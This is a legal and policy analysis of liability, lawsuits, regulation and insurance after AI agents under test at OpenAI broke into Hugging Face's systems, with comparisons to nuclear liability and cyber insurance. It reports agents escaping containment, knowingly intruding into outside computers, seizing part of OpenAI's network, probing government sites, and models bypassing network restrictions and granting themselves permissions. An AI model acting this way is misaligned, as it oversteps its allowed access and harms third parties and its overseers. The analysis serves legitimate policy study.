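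Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care for companies releasing AI agents would cover financial loss. But OpenAI had not released the model most responsible for the breach, so the duty would apply to that model only if a court extended it to testing. A 2024 RAND primer on tort liability for large-scale AI damages, which Ramakrishnan co-wrote, supports some extension. It lists careless testing among the activities that could make a developer liable, and warns that developers who fall short of the industry's leading safety practices increase their exposure.

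Strict liability would not solve the problem, because product liability does not apply to a model that nobody sold, and strict liability for dangerous activities normally covers only physical harm.

Computer-misuse laws cover the cost of dealing with a break-in, but they require intent. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim can sue over intentional unauthorised access that costs it at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating it. The act bars suits over negligent software design, so Hugging Face could not use it to sue over a badly built test environment. California's equivalent requires the defendant to have acted knowingly.

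Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, raises the same problem of intent, because OpenAI's staff meant to run a test, not to enter anyone else's computers. California's supreme court held in 2003 that the plaintiff must also show harm to the computer system itself, which Hugging Face could probably do because the agents ran their own code on its servers. Negligence therefore fits OpenAI's apparent fault but may not cover Hugging Face's loss. The computer-misuse laws cover that loss but may not apply to an unintended intrusion.

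### Whether an agent's knowledge counts as the developer's

Hugging Face could try to close this gap by comparing the agents to employees. An employer is normally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, sometimes even for acts it has forbidden, and courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. The agents broke in to do better at a task OpenAI set them, much as a salesperson might pay a bribe to meet a target. In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". If a court treated that as OpenAI's knowledge, Hugging Face could meet the intent requirement much more easily.

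American agency law rejects the comparison. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also calls AI systems tools. In The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, he argues that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His example better fits a criminal who uses a model to hack than OpenAI, which never told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

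If the agents are tools, OpenAI can still be responsible for what they did, and California's AB 316 stops it from arguing that they acted autonomously. But a tool has no knowledge of its own, so the plaintiff must show that a person at OpenAI knew, or else prove *wilful blindness*, meaning that someone suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. In OpenAI's account, one team failed to pass on what it had seen, which looks more like negligence. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it was merely negligent about a break-in after July, because by then it knew what its agents could do.

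### The suits and investigations so far

The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that the agents had not attacked. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this either knowingly or through wilful blindness.

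LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over business practices that break other laws, in this case the state's anti-hacking statute. LASST claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The claim has some precedent, since California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

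LASST wants an injunction and no damages, which private plaintiffs cannot recover under the Unfair Competition Law. The order would bar OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorisation or causing its agents to do so. This would be an alignment requirement, though the word "knowingly" would leave OpenAI room to argue that it had not foreseen a particular escape. The order would add little to what the anti-hacking statute already forbids, except that OpenAI could face penalties for contempt of court. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz that he hoped it would make OpenAI and its competitors change how they develop models.

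Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI when LASST did. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources. No settlement appears to be public.

State officials have been more aggressive. Alabama's attorney general announced an inquiry on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show it could control them. The Iowa office's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, says OpenAI may have broken consumer protection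 and data privacy laws. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Any incident report that OpenAI filed under SB 53 is confidential.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A person familiar with the inquiry told reporters that it would probably consider harm to consumers from rogue AI systems, and that the agency planned to demand documents and question executives. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The FTC has not said whether it found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

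The FTC has an advantage over a private plaintiff because it can act against an unfair practice without proving intent. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that the benefits do not outweigh the harm. It has used this power against companies with careless data security, often obtaining orders that require outside assessments for 20 years. A similar order requiring OpenAI to contain agents during testing would be a stronger alignment requirement than anything in SB 53, because OpenAI could not rewrite it.

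### Which policy would pay

No insurance claim over the breach is on public record, and neither company's policies are public, so this analysis relies on common policy wording.

| Policy | Loss it might cover | Wording in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cyber policy | Investigation, repairs and lost income | Whether unauthorised access requires a human attacker |
| OpenAI's errors and omissions policy | A claim by Hugging Face for financial loss | Whether an internal test counts as a service or product supplied to others |
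| OpenAI's general liability policy | Damage to Hugging Face's equipment | Whether there was physical damage, since standard forms do not treat data as tangible property; any AI exclusion |
| OpenAI's cyber policy | Its own repairs, and claims that its weak security let an attack out | Whether agents that OpenAI ran itself count as intruders |
| OpenAI's directors and officers (D&O) policy | Claims that executives ignored the danger | What executives knew when they bought the policy; any AI exclusion |

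Hugging Face's cyber policy is the most likely to pay, because insurers design cyber cover for this kind of event. If the breach cost the company $4 million and its deductible was $250,000, the insurer would pay $3.75 million and would normally acquire the right to recover that sum from OpenAI. The insurer could then bring the lawsuit that Delangue did not want. If Hugging Face had already given up its claims in exchange for computing resources, the insurer might refuse to pay, because it could no longer recover anything from OpenAI.

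OpenAI's insurers would probably ask whether the company had caused the loss on purpose. California law forbids insurers to cover a policyholder's wilful acts but lets them cover its negligence. OpenAI might still be covered even though the agents' actions were deliberate in a sense. In 2018 California's supreme court held that a construction company's own carelessness in hiring and supervising an employee who sexually abused a student could count as an accident under the company's liability policy. OpenAI could similarly argue that careless containment is an accident.

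The computer-misuse laws require knowledge or intent, but a finding that OpenAI's managers knowingly let the agents break in would probably make the loss uninsurable. A plaintiff who proved this could therefore lose access to the insurer's money. That matters less with OpenAI, which could pay Hugging Face's likely costs itself, than with a start-up whose insurance is its main asset.

The May warnings could also put insurance coverage at risk. D&O and errors and omissions policies commonly exclude claims over problems that executives already knew about when they applied. National Law Review warns that a company that describes its use of AI inaccurately on an application may give its insurer grounds to cancel the policy. An insurer might try to cancel if a developer said its test systems were isolated after a team had seen an agent reach the internet. The result would depend partly on whose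 knowledge counts, and many D&O policies protect executives who did not know about the problem.

Insurance written for AI might not help much. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The model that led the attack was an internal research prototype, so OpenAI would have needed to list it before testing. Other policies exclude systems the policyholder cannot explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

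A much larger incident might exhaust the available cover. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to insure a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

### The White House accord and internal reporting

On the day LASST sued, President Trump met AI executives at the White House, where companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce in court. The companies pledged to set up safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

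David Sacks suggested that insurers might use internal safety reports to deny D&O cover, Hindustan Times reported. If they did, a voluntary promise could still cost executives money. Suppose an engineer reports that agents under test sometimes reach the internet, and the board postpones a $2 million fix. The agents then break into a hospital's computer systems, and shareholders sue the directors. If the insurer can use the report to refuse a $20 million claim, the directors may have to pay some of it themselves or rely on the company to pay. That risk would have given them a strong reason to approve the fix.

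They would also have been safer if the engineer had mentioned the problem only in conversation, which could discourage written reports. Delaware law, under which OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, partly counteracts this. Directors there can be personally liable for knowingly ignoring warnings or for making no good-faith effort to monitor their company's central risks. A board that tells staff not to report problems therefore lowers its risk of the first kind of liability but raises its risk of the second.

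A plain threat to deny cover seems more likely to discourage internal reporting than to encourage it. Managers decide every day what to put in writing, while large claims are rare and insurers can't easily detect a missing report. An insurer could improve the incentive by requiring a working reporting system as a condition of cover and refusing to pay only when the company did nothing about a reported problem. At OpenAI in May, a warning did not reach the people who needed it, and penalising companies for having records of warnings would make that problem worse.

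### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

By 28 July OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. It delayed training runs and put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning. It also tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed its work somewhat. In *Path to Astra* (2026) OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Keith adds that OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model that month over safety concerns.

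Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

OpenAI made its first changes before anyone had sued over the breach. It restricted the model four weeks before Alabama announced its investigation and two months before LASST sued. OpenAI's lawyers would have expected claims from the start, but the company had other reasons to act. The agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network, which the company would have had to repair even if nobody could sue. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of the abilities of Astra, its next major model.

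Anthropic made its changes without facing a comparable lawsuit, as far as public reports show. Both companies were planning to go public, so they had investors as well as customers to reassure. Hugging Face's clean-up costs are probably small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. Security and reputation therefore explain the summer pauses better than the fear of paying damages. Regulators may have had more influence on OpenAI's September pause, because the company was under investigation by then.

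Liability has had a clearer effect on what the companies disclose, though it could lead them to disclose more or less. Investors can sue a company that leaves important risks out of its share-sale documents, and Anthropic admits in its filing that its models have got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions. But LASST used OpenAI's published account of the test against the company, which gives the next developer whose agents escape a reason to publish less.

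## Nuclear liability insurance and the proposals to copy it for AI

OpenAI could pay for the damage at Hugging Face out of its own funds. A far larger accident could bankrupt a developer and use up its insurance, leaving victims with only part of what they were owed. Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not cover an accident that could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Several scholars now cite it as a model for frontier AI, but they want to copy different parts of it.

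### How Price-Anderson pays for an accident

The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to carry insurance, makes all of them help pay for a large accident at any one plant, and caps what they owe in total. The table shows how this works for large reactors, using figures from the Congressional Research Service report *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it would pay for one accident |
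|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
| Losses above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically; Congress would decide | No set amount |

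The first layer must be as large as private insurers will offer. According to the American Nuclear Society, it rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024. Owners pay a *retrospective premium* only after an accident. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for the full amount.

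The act also *channels* liability to the operator. If a faulty valve causes a leak that contaminates a farm, the operator's cover pays, even if the valve's manufacturer was at fault. After a severe release, the operator must also waive most of its legal defences, which makes its liability nearly strict. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but the compulsory cover fills that gap up to the cap. Businesses that lose cover through AI exclusions have no comparable replacement.

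The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In total they paid about $71 million, roughly half of the private cover then available. No American accident has reached the second layer.

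### Nuclear insurers and peer inspection

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers, is the only seller of first-layer liability cover. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a *mutual* (an insurer owned by the companies it insures), covers the cost of cleaning up the plant itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, made cleanup insurance compulsory after the Three Mile Island accident. Each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion of it.

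American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants and give each one an engineering rating. A bad rating adds a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the commission's findings and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Reactor operators founded INPO within a year of Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other operators, grade each plant against INPO's own standards, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest. INPO cannot close a plant, but Nuclear Electric considers the grades when setting premiums. A poor grade also worries the other operators, who would have to help pay for a serious accident.

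The evidence that nuclear insurers estimated the danger well is stronger than the evidence that they reduced it. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

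American reactors have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they did in 1980, and none has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. INPO and the insurers may deserve some of the credit, but the insurers' contribution is hard to separate from other causes. The commission also tightened its rules after the accident, operators learned from experience, and a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money. Proposals to copy the insurance for AI should also take into account that nuclear operators need a licence from a regulator that can shut them down.

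### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it lets the industry avoid paying the full cost of its worst accidents. Media estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service put the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, at more than $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. If one reactor did $90 billion of damage, the American industry would owe $16.3 billion, or 18%.

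Supporters answer that the act guarantees victims a source of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or not as quickly, and that it has cost taxpayers little. These are good reasons to require insurance, but not to cap liability. The cap gives a company something of value even if no accident happens, because it removes liability for part of the harm the company might cause. Nobody knows how much this is worth, because the chance of an accident with damage exceeding the cap is unknown.

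Sharing the cost also weakens each operator's incentive to prevent accidents. In a $16.3 billion accident, an operator with one reactor would pay about $166 million in retrospective premiums, and other operators and the insurer would pay nearly all the rest. The operator would still have a strong reason to be careful, because it would lose its reactor too. An AI developer might lose much less physical property in an accident that mostly harmed outsiders.

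### Why a rich developer might skip a worthwhile precaution

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected cost to society is $500 million a year. The developer is worth $100 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost is only $100 million a year. It is judgment-proof for the remaining $400 billion.

A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve the risk and reduce society's expected losses by $250 million, so the developer would be negligent under the Hand formula to omit it. But the precaution would save the developer only $50 million. If the developer cares only about money, it will skip the precaution and accept the small risk of bankruptcy.

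In 2025 Trout wrote that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion judgment, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. A $500 billion judgment would threaten many more developers. He doubted that any company could buy more than $20 billion of insurance. For the largest companies, he thinks other distortions matter more than inability to pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

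One way to close the gap is to make the developer pay before a catastrophe happens. Weil proposes that when a developer's practices cause a smaller accident and nearly cause a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

In the example, the developer ignores $400 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the same practices also have a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident, in which an agent escapes but someone stops it in time. If the court added $40 billion in punitive damages, the expected penalty would be 1% of that, or $400 million a year. A precaution that halved both risks would save the developer about $200 million in expected penalties, in addition to the original $50 million saving, so it would be worth its $200 million cost.

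The calculation depends on near misses being common enough. If a near miss had only a 0.2% chance of happening each year, the award would have to be $200 billion, twice what the developer is worth. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous harm might cause no near misses.

American law is another obstacle. In the example, the punitive damages are 800 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. A plaintiff also needs a valid claim for the smaller accident. Hugging Face might not have a negligence claim, because its losses were probably mostly financial.

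### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to insure against the harms they are reasonably likely to cause. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were financially sound. Insurers would assess the technology and base premiums on the computation used to train a model, its test results and how widely the developer had deployed it. They would charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous a model was, so a developer could lower its premiums by making its systems easier to examine. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights, would prompt a new assessment.

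Insurance on this scale would not persuade the developer in the example to take the precaution. With $20 billion of cover added to the developer's own $100 billion, the precaution would save the developer and its insurer a combined $60 million, still far less than its $200 million cost. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer can't lose more than its own capital either. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight.

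He also argues that many precautions against ordinary accidents, such as stronger containment during testing, reduce the extreme risks too. Suppose the $200 million precaution also halved a 4% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. That would cut expected losses by $200 million a year, enough to pay for the precaution. But a developer worth $100 billion could pay for the $10 billion accident itself, so it would have this incentive even without insurance. Compulsory cover would make more difference to a start-up that couldn't pay, or to a company whose managers underestimated the risk.

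Trout wants a narrower mandate with higher limits. It would require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, with about $2 billion or more of cover each. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure or widespread harm from AI agents. Developers could not use their own captive insurers, because a captive would do little to correct its owner's judgement.

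Trout compares this with a broad mandate that would require many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for everyday harms. Insurers would divide their attention among many policies and wait to learn about the risk from claims. If the law allowed captives, the largest developers would insure themselves.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover on the scale he wants, so he proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If the developers failed to agree, governments would make insurance companies form a pool like American Nuclear Insurers. He prefers a mutual because it would return surplus premiums to its members, could borrow their engineers, and would gain from safety research that all its members could use.

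A mutual could change the example by splitting the cost of the precaution among its members. If five developers faced the same risk and the precaution were a research programme they could all use, each would pay $40 million for something that saved it $50 million. Developers could not split the cost this way for a precaution that each had to buy separately, such as monitoring its own agents. The mutual could still make such a precaution a condition of cover, but Trout's $2 billion policy would add only $1 million a year to what the precaution saved.

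### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose raising money from investors through *catastrophe bonds*, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a special company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a catastrophe met the bond's conditions, the money would go towards the losses and the investors would lose some or all of it.

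The paper assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the money at risk each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million. According to the paper, the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

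The payments would encourage precautions if they depended on safety. Reti and Weil suggest an independent index that scores each developer, so that safer developers pay less. In a $5 billion market, each of the five developers would pay $100 million to $140 million a year. If halving the risk also halved that payment, the precaution in the example would save the developer another $50 million to $70 million. With the earlier $50 million, the total saving would be $100 million to $120 million, still less than the precaution's cost.

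The bond must also define what counts as a catastrophe. It could pay out only after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. Payment after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might not correspond to actual harm. Payment could instead depend on total AI losses across the industry, but that would weaken each developer's incentive to prevent its own accidents. The paper suggests a combination in which money is set aside after a technical failure and paid out once a court confirms liability.

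An AI catastrophe would probably make AI shares fall, so investors might lose money on their bonds and their shares at the same time. Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes don't usually make share prices fall. The paper responds that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

### Making developers pay for one another's accidents

Weil suggests *shared residual liability* for losses too large to insure. Every frontier developer would owe a share of the losses from any catastrophe that one of them caused, much as every nuclear operator owes retrospective premiums. Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed a scheme of this kind in 2025.

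Suppose the careless developer has four competitors, each also worth $100 billion. Together, the five companies could pay the whole $500 billion. The precaution would still save the careless developer only $50 million a year, but it would save the four competitors a combined $200 million a year. They would have good reason to demand the precaution or help pay for it.

Nuclear operators exert this kind of pressure through INPO. AI developers would find it harder because they compete more directly and guard the details of their models. Competition law might also limit what they could agree to. If the catastrophe lowered the value of every AI company, the five might no longer have $500 billion between them when victims needed it.

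### A federal backstop

CSIS proposes that the federal government prepare to pay for AI losses too large for insurers and developers to cover. Like Price-Anderson, the proposal has three layers: private insurance would pay first, then a pool funded by the industry, then the government. CSIS borrows illustrative figures from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, with about $500 million of private insurance and tens of billions of dollars in the pool. CSIS would first build a database of AI incidents, because Congress can't sensibly set these amounts without records of losses. It would also define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides.

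Having a plan ready for a catastrophe could prevent further damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophe with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover, which delayed construction and grounded aircraft. Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002.

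A backstop helps victims, but it could give the developer in the example less reason to take the precaution. If the backstop came with a Price-Anderson-style cap, and each of five developers owed $6 billion to a $30 billion pool, the developer's expected cost would fall from $100 million a year to $6 million. The precaution would then save it only $3 million. CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if nobody ever needed it, but the promise of one could make developers less careful even in years without a claim.

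Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for this cover, based on their risk. If it charged the developer in the example $400 million a year and halved the charge for taking the precaution, the developer would take the precaution because doing so would save it $250 million in all. The government would have to estimate the risk correctly, which is the hardest part of every scheme here. The Energy Department doesn't use this kind of financial incentive at its own nuclear sites. It pays for its contractors' nuclear liability in full, but it can fine them for safety violations, and employees can face criminal penalties.

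### Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell which frontier developers are riskier. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and can set it high when they have little evidence. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses, and commercial reactors before any had melted down.

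The nuclear precedent is encouraging but limited. Engineers could study how a reactor core might overheat, while an AI catastrophe could take many forms, including some that nobody has thought of. Trout finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they recognise but fail badly with those they overlook. Before September 2001, they usually included terrorism cover in business policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout wants insurers to search systematically for new threats. The nuclear precedent is also limited because nuclear insurers capped their policies and so did not have to price the largest losses.

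### Finding enough money

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects the private market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Nuclear operators pay about 0.3% of the limit, an average of $1.5 million a year for each site's $500 million of cover. Nuclear insurers have a long and profitable record, but Trout notes that their maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957 after adjusting for inflation. Operators provide most of the money in the Price-Anderson system.

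This favours a mutual or shared liability over a plan that depends on ordinary insurers expanding. Trout also thinks channelling liability to one company would help, because insurers could concentrate their capital on a single policy instead of reserving some for each company involved. Weil proposes that the government share losses above what private insurers could bear.

### Should one insurer cover every developer?

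Weil and Trout disagree about competition among insurers. Weil thinks insurers would compete to price risk accurately, since a company that charged too little would lose money on claims. Trout worries that they would charge too little to win customers, and would underinvest in safety research that competitors could copy. He expects the mandate he proposes to produce a single specialist insurer, which would keep more of the benefit of its research.

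A single insurer covering every AI developer might avoid promoting a better safety test. Under negligence law, courts compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry, so promoting the test would make developers that hadn't adopted it easier to sue. Trout acknowledges this and recommends strict liability, which would make industry practice irrelevant. A single insurer could also overcharge or resist new methods. A mutual, which its policyholders own, has less reason to overcharge them, but they might prefer a lenient insurer. Trout would require the mutual to have a high financial-strength rating, to help it resist pressure to set premiums too low.

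### Could a mandate stop development?

If developers had to buy insurance that nobody would sell, the mandate would amount to a ban. Trout agrees that halting AI development this way would be a poor outcome, so he wants governments to be ready to form a pool. With an annual premium of 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford. For smaller developers, he suggests scaling the required cover to their activity. Price-Anderson similarly requires much less insurance for small reactors.

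Weil is less worried. He says that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices, "that is the system working". This is persuasive when the premium is high because the developer is dangerous, but less so when insurers charge every developer a high price because they don't understand the technology.

### Harms that no payment can repair

Money can't compensate for human extinction, and no insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Weil and Trout both accept this but argue that preventing smaller catastrophes should also make the largest ones less likely. Weil cites the Hugging Face breach, where weakened safeguards and failed containment caused a modest loss but could have contributed to a much worse one.

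Their reply is convincing for escaped agents and stolen model weights, but less so for a model that deceives its developers without causing any loss. Insurers learn about risk from claims and tests, and such a model could pass the tests and produce no claims. Trout also takes seriously the concern that effective private insurance could discourage governments from building their own expertise, which they would need most for harms like these.

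### Has any legislature required it?

No legislature appears to have made liability insurance compulsory for frontier AI developers. California, New York and Illinois regulate these companies without requiring them to carry insurance. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits, but legislators would have to amend the bill to link those audits to insurance, as Weil wants. A less prominent state bill may include an insurance requirement, since state legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills every year.

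The European Parliament came closest to compulsory AI liability insurance in October 2020, when it asked the Commission to propose it for companies that operate high-risk AI systems. The request predated today's frontier developers. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive and planned to reconsider it later, but then withdrew the whole proposal.

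## Cyber insurance and other evidence on whether insurers reduce harm

Making frontier developers buy insurance would reduce harm only if insurers prevented more accidents than their cover encouraged. We can't tell from nuclear power whether they would, because the regulator tightened its rules while insurers were inspecting the plants. Researchers have studied the same question in cybersecurity, fuel storage, medicine, motoring and company management, with mixed results.

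The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that an insurer acts much like a regulator when it judges safety measures, and much like a court when it works out who caused a loss. Trout lists supporters' examples of insurers enforcing private safety codes, auditing their customers, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter regulation.

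Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the opposing case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). By Trout's account, critics' examples include insurers that charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Neither side denies that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often, by how much and what makes it possible.

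### Twenty years of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, because in both fields the technology changes quickly and most companies depend on the same few suppliers. It grew out of liability for data breaches. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to notify people of breaches of their personal data, and those people began to sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study which found that a breach cost the average company $1.07 million in legal expenses, $990,000 for detection and investigation, and $170,000 for notification. Insurers sold policies to cover these costs and later added coverage for ransomware and other attacks.

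Officials hoped insurers would also improve security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which controls worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also update their requirements at every annual renewal, while a new regulation might take years.

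The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve security. Their first explanation is poor data. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and they had good reasons not to. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were an unreliable guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

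Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, in which a company would say whether it encrypted its data, but the insurer could not tell from the answer whether it did so properly. More thorough checks cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry.

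Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy pays 90% of a company's losses from attacks. A new security control would cost $40,000 a year and cut expected losses from $200,000 to $120,000. That would reduce the company's share of the losses by $8,000 and the insurer's by $72,000. If the premium depends only on revenue, the company has no financial reason to buy the control. A $35,000 discount would leave both better off, but the insurer can't sensibly offer it without knowing whether the company really uses the control.

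Lawyers have made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee breach investigations. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs might obtain it. In his reply, Trout adds that some lawyers have prevented outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

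Schwarcz and Wolff interpret the industry's history but do not measure its effect, and nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without insurance. They are more convincing about why the hoped-for mechanism failed. They also point out that the optimism delayed legislation, and that Congress did not pass a general law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Washington meeting.

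### The spread of multi-factor authentication

Insurers' more recent behaviour is the best evidence against this pessimistic account. Trout reports that insurers now agree on requiring certain controls. One is multi-factor authentication, which makes users confirm a login with something besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Another is endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Insurers also scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, sometimes with help from cloud providers, so they depend less on annual questionnaires.

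Insurers probably deserve some credit for the spread of multi-factor authentication, but it is unclear how much. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* attributes the spread to insurers' nervousness about cyber risk in the 2010s. The ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020 seem a more likely turning point, because they gave insurers a strong reason to require it. But the attacks also frightened the companies themselves, and governments were demanding multi-factor authentication too. New York's financial regulator had required it of many banks and insurers since 2018, and President Biden ordered federal agencies to adopt it in 2021.

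Even if insurers did cause companies to adopt multi-factor authentication, this would reduce harm only if it stopped attacks. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the insurance broker Marsh, compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that used multi-factor authentication for every important login were roughly 30% less likely to suffer a successful attack. Those that used it for only some of these logins benefited much less. Companies that are thorough about logins are probably thorough about other things too, so some of the 30% may reflect better management.

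The same analysis found a much larger, nearly sixfold difference for automated *hardening*, which applies secure settings across a company's computers. Trout does not name hardening among the controls that the industry requires. That supports Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls matter most.

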